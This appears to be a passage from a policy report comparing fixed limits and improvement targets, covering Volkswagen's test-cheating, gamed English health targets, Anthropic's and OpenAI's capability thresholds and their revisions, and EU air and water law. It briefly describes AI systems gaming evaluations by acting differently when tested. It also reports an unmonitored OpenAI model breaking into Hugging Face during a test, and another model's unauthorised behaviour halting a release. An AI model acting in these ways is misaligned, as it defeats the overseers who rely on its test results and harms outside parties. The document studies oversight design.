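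A company can also tune its product to the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software switched the full pollution controls on only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road they produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

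Repeating the official test could not have revealed this. The investigation began after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions in use in 2014, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, or about $7,300 per car, in addition to separate multi-billion-dollar settlements. But the method had worked for several years, and a company that expected never to be caught would have considered it cheap.

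An AI developer could do something similar by training a chatbot on the test questions or by making it more cautious in conversations that look like a test. This would defeat a year-on-year target as easily as a fixed limit, since both depend on the same score. The remedy is to measure in normal use, at times the developer can't predict. In September 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks on manufacturers. Gaps in measurement create the same opportunity without any software, as happened with American air monitors that do not run every day.

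Finally, whoever controls the limit can loosen it. In 2004 England required hospitals to deal with 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and later reduced this to 95%, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. A hospital with 4% of its patients over the limit therefore went from failing to passing without treating anyone faster. There can be good reasons for such a change, as some patients do need longer. Some American states similarly lowered the pass mark on school tests. A clause could require a notice period before any looser limit took effect, and require organisations to report their results against both the old and new limits for several years.

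### Evidence from English health targets

English health policy in the early 2000s offers evidence on both the ratchet effect and the threshold effect. From 2001 the government gave each public health organisation a star rating that depended heavily on a few key targets, and managers with poor results risked dismissal. Bevan and Hood argue that a regulator who tries to cure one effect tends to worsen the other. Targets based on past performance stop good organisations from sliding back but encourage them to hold back improvement. If all organisations have the same target, they have no reason to hold back, but they are encouraged to settle near the target.

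The evidence for threshold effects is stronger. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. When the target became important for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%, but services generally aimed to meet the 75% target, not exceed it. Inspectors found that a third of services had "corrected" their response times to come in under eight minutes. In some records, the number of responses rose sharply at eight minutes and then dropped, where accurate records would show a gradual decline. Services also classified calls differently, logging anywhere from under 10% to over 50% as life-threatening.

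Hospitals found ways to meet the four-hour target too. Some brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring, and some made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department could see them in time. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years. This harm came from the choice of measure, since a requirement to shorten waits for new patients by 10% a year could have had the same result.

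They have less evidence from England for the ratchet effect, mainly an earlier study that found it in health care cost targets in the 1990s. They rely more on Soviet industry, where a wise factory director was said to exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

The targets produced real improvements despite the manipulation. The official share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Patients reported a smaller improvement. In surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. Waits for planned treatment also improved more in England than in the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had officially waited more than a year for admission to hospital, compared with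 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), a later study of how patients' departure times clustered around the four-hour limit, also found mixed effects. It estimates that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, although doctors also admitted more patients and treated them more intensively. A limit can therefore do more good than harm even when clustering just below it shows that it distorts decisions.

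In the investigations that Bevan and Hood review, between 7% and 33% of organisations had manipulated their results. These figures are rough, because nobody audited the data systematically and most cases were found by accident. Bevan and Hood suggest that the government had little interest in looking for manipulation, since it also benefited from good results. They recommend regular audits of the underlying data, visits by inspectors, and some randomness in what inspectors check and when. These measures would work equally well for fixed limits and improvement targets.

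### Data for a fair comparison

None of this research compares a fixed limit with an improvement target in the same industry, so it can't show which kind organisations can meet with less action. Counting the ways to meet each kind with little action doesn't settle the question either. Improvement targets can be met in more of these ways, but careful drafting rules out most of them, and Volkswagen needed only one method to pass tests against a fixed emissions limit.

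A fair comparison would need a measure of harm that the company neither produces nor can anticipate. Measurements on the road did this for cars, and patient surveys did it in part for hospitals. For a chatbot, outside reviewers could sample real conversations, with protection for users' privacy, without telling the developer when. Researchers would also have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, for instance from similar products in a country that doesn't have one. The share of a reported improvement that is due to the rule is then

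$$\frac{\text{independently measured improvement} - \text{improvement expected anyway}}{\text{reported improvement}}$$

If a developer reports a 40% fall in harmful answers, but reviewers find a fall of only 25% and similar chatbots elsewhere improved by 15%, the rule produced a fall of 10 percentage points, a quarter of what the developer reported. Dividing the developer's compliance spending by those 10 points gives a cost per point that researchers can compare across rules. Companies seldom publish what they spend on compliance, so a regulator would have to require them to disclose it.

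The clearest test would be for a regulator to assign chatbots at random either to a limit of 5 that applies after three years or to cuts of 25% a year from the previous year's result. For a chatbot that starts at 12, both rules require almost the same level after three years. The regulator could then see directly whether the rules differed in how much real improvement they produced or what it cost.

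Even without an experiment, published scores would provide some evidence. If many chatbots scored between 4.5 and 5 and few scored lower, their developers would probably be stopping at the limit or adjusting their results. If developers regularly beat their year-on-year targets, but only slightly, they might be holding improvements back. The regulator could check this by calculating future targets from a fixed baseline, because developers that had been holding back should then improve quickly. CCU's sales responded immediately when its goals changed.

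These methods work for harmful answers, which are frequent enough to count. For catastrophes, researchers would have to compare substitute measures, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, and those show only part of the risk.

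## How AI developers have applied their own limits and goals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built models that reached, or came close to, thresholds the companies had set in advance. Their records offer some direct evidence on whether developers keep to a limit once doing so becomes a burden. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also relied on public goals for its safeguards, which allows a rough comparison of limits and goals within one company. This evidence is weaker than that on ambulance services or car makers, because the developers wrote the rules, took most of the measurements and chose what to publish.

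### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund read this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, although a clause about reckless competitors allowed an exception.

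Anthropic changed or dropped some of its detailed requirements within about a year. In October 2024 it reviewed its compliance and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced a prescribed test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain couldn't establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, and few companies publish such a list. But in three of the four cases it responded by changing the rule. It extended the deadline to six months, reworded the requirement on tests, and dropped the sixfold margin because its methods couldn't support one.

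These changes may have been improvements, since careful tests every six months may well be safer than rushed tests every three. The same revision also loosened a threshold that had originally required stronger safeguards for any model able to copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic had concluded that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it first thought, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation.

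Anthropic also dropped a promise shortly before it would have applied. In 2023 it had committed to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to specify the next level's tests in advance, arguing that capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. Two months later, in May, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that it did have capability thresholds for the fourth level, but it had not written the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. Earlier in May it had also narrowed the third level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that biological misuse at this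 level would more likely come from many users getting around the safeguards than from an employee stealing the model.

However, Anthropic kept the central requirement. Its tests suggested that Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that making something like COVID with the model's help "might be possible". The company applied the third-level safeguards without establishing that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready by then, so Anthropic did not have to choose between following the rule and releasing the model.

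### The threshold Anthropic could no longer rule out

Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for AI that does AI research. A model crossed it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

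On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, as Anthropic was losing confidence that the duty to write an affirmative case didn't apply, version 3.0 of the policy removed that duty and replaced the threshold with a higher one. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic raised the threshold because a model was about to cross it. A rewrite of this size must have taken longer than two weeks, and the new risk reports may contain much of the same analysis as an affirmative case.

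### Old and new wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares this version with the earlier terms, as Williams and Freund report them.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | No training or deployment of dangerous models unless measures "keep risks below acceptable levels" | A recommendation to all developers, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
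| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Third-level safeguards required above the threshold | Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" its third-level safeguards |
| Protection of model weights from states | Fourth-level security required at higher thresholds | A recommendation to all developers; Anthropic will run ambitious security research projects |
| Automated research | Affirmative case required | Recommends a "strong argument" for safety; Anthropic will pursue its own roadmap goals |
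| Future safeguards | Levels laid out for two steps ahead | Laid out for the next step only |
| Progress on safeguards | No published roadmap | A roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

In most rows of the table, an aim or a recommendation replaces a duty. The promise to "maintain or improve" is firmer, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. This promise is a no-deterioration duty with a partly fixed baseline, because the classifiers that screen conversations must stay at least as robust as Anthropic's first version.

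Anthropic's promise to maintain its safeguards does not limit the risk itself. If the safeguards stop 90% of would-be attackers and a new model gives twice as much help to those who get through, the added risk doubles even though Anthropic has kept its promise. To hold the risk constant, the safeguards would have to stop 95%. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for the weapons these safeguards cover, under which a model must not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it does not guarantee this because attackers adapt.

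Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps all of these phrases. It still seems to have been the latest version in mid-November, when the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

### The first goals met

Anthropic wants the roadmap to supply the pressure that launch requirements used to create. The company promises to report whether it achieves its goals, to set new ones when it does, and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. On 2 April 2026, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic said it had met two goals. It had launched its "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways to protect models from the best-resourced attackers. It had also finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

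Neither achievement shows that risk fell. A state that could steal Anthropic's models before the projects launched could presumably still steal them the day after. The company didn't claim otherwise, and it replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for them, which is how a roadmap should work.

Some of Anthropic's other plans do concern results. The company wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for reporting weaknesses. An auditor could give both groups the same model for the same period and count the distinct weaknesses each found. This is a relative criterion, so Anthropic could also meet it by letting the bounty programmes shrink, and it doesn't require the company to repair the weaknesses found. A goal more closely tied to the risk would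 set a maximum success rate for attacks by outside testers and a date for reaching it.

### Disagreement over the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and pause when necessary, which would have meant falling behind; keep the promise on paper but use the escape clause; or drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

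They also identify problems. Anthropic had not corrected people who took the promise as binding, and those people now have less reason to trust the next one. Other companies may copy the weaker terms without adopting the risk reports or the roadmap. Anthropic could also have bound itself more tightly with little sacrifice, for example by committing to minimum spending on its roadmap goals or to board approval for models above a certain capability level.

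Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to rely on trust. He adds that people had made important decisions based on the old promises. Anthropic presents its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, so he infers that a company that does less is accepting too much risk. He cites AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's view that such a shortfall would mean Anthropic's experiment in governing itself had failed.

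Williams and Freund seem right that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody intends to keep. But their argument is a poor defence of self-imposed limits, because if informed observers never expected Anthropic to pause, the promise did little to restrain the company even while it was in force. Mowshowitz's complaint supports the same conclusion, since people relied on a limit that Anthropic was free to remove. Both accounts suggest that a developer's own threshold is fixed only until the developer rewrites it, but they offer little evidence about thresholds that somebody else controls.

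### A fixed trigger on a rate of progress

In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a threshold for automated research that combines a fixed number with a trend. A model would cross it if it could compress into one year two years of the AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant capabilities improving twice as fast. The original wording could also have meant researchers becoming twice as productive.

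The July version offers two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Alternatively, progress might speed up dramatically. If $v$ is the current rate of progress, $v_e$ the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and $v_f$ the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models, the condition is

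$$v \ge 2 \times \max(v_e, v_f)$$

Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further if it continues. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

Progress in AI compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be $9^2 = 81$ times.

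The factor of 2 is stated in advance, as a fixed threshold should be, but it applies to the speed of progress, so a very dangerous model that arrived on the usual schedule would not cross it. The result also depends on which years count as free of AI's help. Suppose a company's capability score used to rise by 10 points a year, then by 14 during a long speed-up, and now rises by 24. If other factors caused the first speed-up, the baseline is 14 and the trigger is 28, which the company hasn't reached. If AI caused it, the baseline is 10 and the trigger is 20, which the company has passed.

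Anthropic faces this problem in practice. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was fairly confident its speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI, but that AI was a key factor in keeping the faster pace going. The February wording at least had a fixed baseline, whereas the July wording requires an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without its own help, which nobody can observe.

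### Crossing the threshold by forecast

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to mid-July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a less certain estimate, centered just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

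The evaluator METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

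The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate. Anthropic could truthfully publish "less than 2", although "about 2" would have told readers more. A precise threshold doesn't prevent such reporting when the measurement is vague and the company reporting it prefers a result on one side.

METR then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the pace of progress only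 about doubled, which shows why Anthropic didn't define its threshold by productivity.

METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this estimate and a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

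Anthropic announced the crossing in documents for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner traces the changes in its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These last two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

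A forecast is a sensible basis for this declaration because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for them would add its safeguards too late. But a forecast is harder to audit than benchmark results, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The episode gives some support to Anthropic's argument that developers will declare crossings more readily when they don't have to pause, since the company declared this one before its measurements were conclusive. But it also had another motive, because a false or misleading prospectus can bring legal penalties. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the crossing may have become public more because of investors' legal protections than because of the voluntary policy.

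Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to completing its security projects, recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for threats, testing its models systematically for bad tendencies, and publishing risk reports with outside review. The only delays it promises at this point depend on what its competitors do. Those promises apply to "highly capable" models, and a model counts as one if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed based on a forecast, but no existing model has, Anthropic could argue that the promises to delay don't apply yet.

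Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final decisions on its risk reports. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of crossing the threshold, so part of the response remained undecided even though the trigger was fixed.

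### The training delay and the 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident. If safety progress isn't satisfactory by January, the company will extend the delay.

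The research threshold did not formally cause this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month to a new base model, to protect its weights from theft, two weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met. The article also cites a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its lead over competitors. For most of that time, version 3.0 or one of its later revisions was in force, none of which contained a general promise to pause.

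These delays are the best evidence for leaving such decisions to judgement, because Anthropic slowed down, at some cost, when its published limits did not require it to. The evidence would be stronger if anyone outside the company had seen the original schedule. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The article concedes that the legal risk of a false prospectus makes it likely that Anthropic moved something in its schedule.

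The 14-day rule is a shorter, voluntary version of the waiting period that Amodei proposes for legislation, with a similar exemption for safety work. In its assessment, METR identified three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. If the rule had applied to all three, the newest model would have been unavailable for capability research for 42 of roughly 120 days. This would have slowed progress by much less than a third, because researchers could have continued with the previous model.

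An outsider with enough access could check both measures. Dated training plans and records of computer use would show whether Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining. Records of which teams used a new model, and for what, would show whether Anthropic had kept to the 14 days. Classifying the research would be hardest, since a better method of training models to follow instructions could improve both safety and capability.

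Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company. They would be the natural people to do this, but their access is still incomplete, partly to protect intellectual property, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows the main procedures in its policy. The July version of the policy contains neither the delay nor the 14-day rule, so the review wouldn't necessarily cover them.

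### OpenAI's thresholds and its unplanned decisions

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on the model. Of all the decisions by either company, this comes closest to a limit that stopped development, although OpenAI decided how long the pause would last. In September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. It then released Astra to selected organisations first and reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

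Astra therefore needed special treatment under a stated threshold, but the choice of treatment was a matter of judgement. OpenAI's framework has no numerical standard for how well safeguards must work, so the threshold could not determine how many people could be given access to the model or how high a success rate for misuse attempts was acceptable.

If a safeguard applies only to models above a certain level of capability, a developer will leave it off any model it wrongly judges to be below that level. In a separate incident in July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

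OpenAI adopted several costly measures only after a break-in. It introduced a new trigger that uses an earlier model, Sol, as its baseline: every model at least as capable as Sol must now be monitored during reinforcement learning, a later phase of training. The monitoring system samples every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed, or about $20 million for a run that would otherwise use $100 million worth. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

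On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its framework. Most of the document dated from December 2023, and the company said it no longer fitted the systems it was building. As Anthropic had in February, OpenAI began revising its limits around the time a model was reaching them. It still applied the old framework when it classified Astra in September, so the limit did affect a decision. A fair judgement of the rewrite will depend on whether it makes the Critical level harder to reach, or reduces what OpenAI must do once a model gets there.

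On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* attributes this to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and the need to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It mentions no threshold, and the decision appears to have been a judgement. The decision went further than the Critical designation had, because OpenAI shelved the planned public release altogether. The problem was the model's behaviour rather than its capability, so a capability threshold might not have caught it. A fixed limit on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in a standard set of tests, could have.

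### A record of decisions under pressure

None of these cases shows what a company would have done without its rule. Anthropic might have put stronger safeguards on Opus 4 anyway, to protect its reputation, and OpenAI might have restricted Astra for fear of lawsuits. Researchers could learn more if developers started a record of each decision before anyone knew the outcome. The record would contain the exact wording of every limit and goal, the planned dates for training and release, the measurements with their uncertainty, and the final decision and the reasons for it. An independent auditor could keep it confidential for about a year to protect trade secrets.

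The auditor would then judge each decision by the wording in force a year earlier. If a company raised a limit two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out crossing it, the auditor would apply the old limit and could separately record whether the new one was better designed. Public goals need the same treatment, so that a company couldn't claim success by replacing a goal about results with one about activity. For both limits and goals, the record should include a measure of risk that the company doesn't produce itself, such as how often outside testers defeat the safeguards before and after the decision.

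A simple comparison of success rates would still favour goals, because companies choose goals they expect to reach. Independent forecasters could estimate in advance how likely a company was to meet each limit or goal if it made no extra effort. Researchers could then compare limits and goals of similar difficulty.

Researchers would also need many more cases. Suppose developers keep to 80% of the fixed limits that become difficult to keep and achieve 50% of equally difficult goals. Researchers would need about 40 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made perhaps a dozen such well-documented decisions between them. Researchers could collect cases faster by including minor requirements, such as deadlines for tests. These come due more often than limits on catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has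 already shown that it can review them in public.

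## How European regulators and courts have enforced each kind

Anthropic and OpenAI largely policed themselves, so their records can't show whether an outsider could prove that a developer had broken a rule. European law on air, water and railways offers better evidence. Its rules bind governments, outsiders can check the results, and private groups have gone to court over air and water. The air rules combine a fixed limit with a percentage reduction. The water and railway rules both forbid deterioration, but with very different results.

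### A limit and a percentage target for air

The European Union's *Directive 2008/50/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) set limits on several pollutants, including nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from traffic and heating in British cities. From 1 January 2010, the limits for this gas "may not be exceeded" anywhere in a member state. A government that couldn't meet the deadline in a particular zone could get up to five more years if it had a plan showing how it would comply by then. Where pollution is already below the limit, the government must keep it there but need only "endeavour" to preserve the best air quality.

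In 2010 the United Kingdom exceeded at least one nitrogen dioxide limit in 40 of its 43 zones. It asked the European Commission for more time in 24 of them. In its plans for the other 16, including London, it expected to comply between 2015 and 2025, and it did not apply for an extension. ClientEarth, an environmental organisation, asked the English courts to order better plans. It lost in the High Court, which thought such an order would involve political choices outside its jurisdiction, and again in the Court of Appeal.

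The government conceded the breach, but the UK Supreme Court still declared it, partly to make clear that immediate enforcement was possible, according to the property magazine Estates Gazette. The Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what a national court had to do about the breach. In *ClientEarth v Secretary of State for the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2014), the Court of Justice held that "may not be exceeded" created an obligation to achieve a result, so a government could not comply merely by drawing up a plan. It also held that people directly affected by the pollution must be able to sue for an adequate plan, and that national courts must take any necessary measure, such as an order, to obtain one. The Supreme Court then allowed ClientEarth's appeal, Estates Gazette reported.

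ClientEarth easily proved the breach because the government's own monitors had recorded it. The dispute was over the remedy, and the Court of Justice settled it almost five years after the deadline. Even then, a judge could not order the air to become clean, only a plan that kept the period of excess pollution "as short as possible".

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had ordered the government to bring air pollution within the limits, and in 2020 it threatened a penalty of €10 million for every six months of delay. Between 2021 and 2023 it ordered the state to pay €40 million in total. In the 2023 decision it halved the rate because the air had improved, but France still had to pay because pollution remained above the limits.

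### The exposure target

The directive also contains a directional criterion for fine particles (PM2.5). Each country averages the readings from monitors in ordinary urban areas over three years. The European Union required a percentage cut in this average between 2010 and 2020, with larger cuts for countries that started with dirtier air.

| Average around 2010 (micrograms per cubic metre) | Required cut by 2020 | Example |
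|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or less | None | 8 may stay at 8 |
| Above 8.5 and below 13 | 10% | 12 to 10.8 |
| 13 to below 18 | 15% | 16 to 13.6 |
| 18 to below 22 | 20% | 20 to 16 |
| 22 or more | All appropriate measures to reach 18 | 24 to 18 |

The target has a rate, a deadline and a baseline, and the three-year average reduces the effect of one unusually windy or still winter. Anyone with the readings can calculate whether a country met its target. The bands produce some odd results, such as requiring a country that started just below 22 to reach about 17.6, while one that started at 22 only had to aim for 18.

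The legal duty was much weaker than a requirement to reach the calculated figure. Governments had to take all necessary measures "not entailing disproportionate costs" with a view to attaining the target. If a country that should have reached 10.8 reached only 11.5, its government could reply that further measures would have cost too much. A claimant would then have to argue about costs as well as pollution. Unlike Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule, which puts the burden of proof on the operator, the directive's article on exposure puts no such burden on governments.

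The same article also set a fixed limit of 20 on the same average for 2015. Governments had to "ensure" that this limit was met, with no exception for cost. Both duties relied on the same monitors and averaging method, so the difference in legal strength came from their wording. The exposure target does not seem to have led to a judgment comparable to the ClientEarth judgment.

Average pollution can also fall while pollution rises in some places. If pollution in two equally populous districts goes from 10 and 30 to 4 and 32, the average falls by 10%, from 20 to 18, but the air in the dirtier district gets worse. The European Union gave this kind of reason in the directive's preamble, explaining that it combined the general reduction with a limit to guarantee a minimum of protection everywhere.

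The European Union has since adopted Directive 2024/2881 to replace the 2008 directive, which expires on 11 December 2026. From 2030 the new directive cuts the annual limit for nitrogen dioxide from 40 to 20 micrograms per cubic metre and the limit for fine particles from 25 to 10. It turns the exposure target into an obligation. It also gives people a right to compensation when authorities damage their health by intentionally or negligently breaking certain rules on air quality plans. If courts treat the new exposure obligation as they treated the nitrogen dioxide limit, governments will no longer be able to use cost as a defence for missing it.

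### The Weser judgment and the duty not to make water worse

The Water Framework Directive of 2000 sets two main duties for surface waters such as rivers and lakes. Member states had to aim for "good" status by the end of 2015, and they must prevent any body of water from deteriorating. An early draft could have allowed very clean waters to decline to the "good" threshold, so the European Parliament proposed making the no-deterioration duty separate.

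Scientists grade each *quality element* of a body of water, such as its fish or its plants, as high, good, moderate, poor or bad. The worst element determines the overall ecological grade, a rule called "one out, all out". Countries compare their methods so that the upper grades mean roughly the same thing in each country.

In 2011 a German federal authority approved three projects to deepen the river Weser for larger container ships. They would have lowered the shipping channel by up to 1.16 metres between the sea and Bremerhaven, and by up to one metre from there upstream to Brake. The authority expected the projects to speed up currents and bring salt water further up the river. It accepted that some waters would get worse, but concluded that this would not legally count as deterioration because none would fall to a lower overall class. Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland (BUND),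 an environmental organisation, challenged the approval.

The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the duty was binding on individual projects and what counted as deterioration. Germany and the Netherlands argued that the duty was only an objective for general planning. The Court disagreed in *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015), usually called the Weser judgment. It held that authorities must refuse any project that may cause deterioration, unless the project qualifies for an exemption. Deterioration occurs as soon as one quality element falls by one class, even if the overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline is a breach.

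A hypothetical river shows the difference:

| Quality element | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | Poor | Poor |
| Invertebrates | Good | Moderate |
| Plants | Good | Good, but close to moderate |
| Overall | Poor | Poor |

This river has not deteriorated under the German authority's reading, because the rating for fish kept the overall grade at poor throughout, but it has under the Court's, because the rating for invertebrates fell by a class. The Court pointed out that the authority's reading would let every element except the worst decline without legal consequences. It would also leave rivers already graded bad unprotected, since there is no lower class.

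Germany had also proposed that only "serious impairment" should count, judged by weighing the harm to the water against economic interests. The Court rejected this because the directive's exemptions already provide for such weighing. Separating breach from justification makes a breach much easier to prove. BUND had to show that an element would fall by a class, and the government then had to justify the project under the exemption.

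The test leaves some room for decline. A commentary on the legal news website Mondaq observed that it seems less strict than the test proposed by the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges. Under that proposal, any detrimental change to an element apparently counted. Suppose scientists score plants from 0 to 1 and "good" runs from 0.6 to 0.8. A project could reduce the score from 0.79 to 0.61 without a breach, but reducing it from 0.61 to 0.59 would be a breach. This fits poorly with the Court's own complaint that the classes are wide. But a court can check whether a score has crossed a published boundary, while a ban on any decline would lead to constant disputes about measurement error.

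In August 2016 the German court ruled that the approval for the Weser projects was unlawful and that the authorities could not carry it out, so the duty stopped the dredging before it began. The approval procedure also helped BUND because the authority had to publish its own forecast of the damage. An AI developer that had to forecast an update's effect on each of its safety measures before release would give outsiders similar evidence, although its forecasts would probably be less reliable than those of tides and currents.

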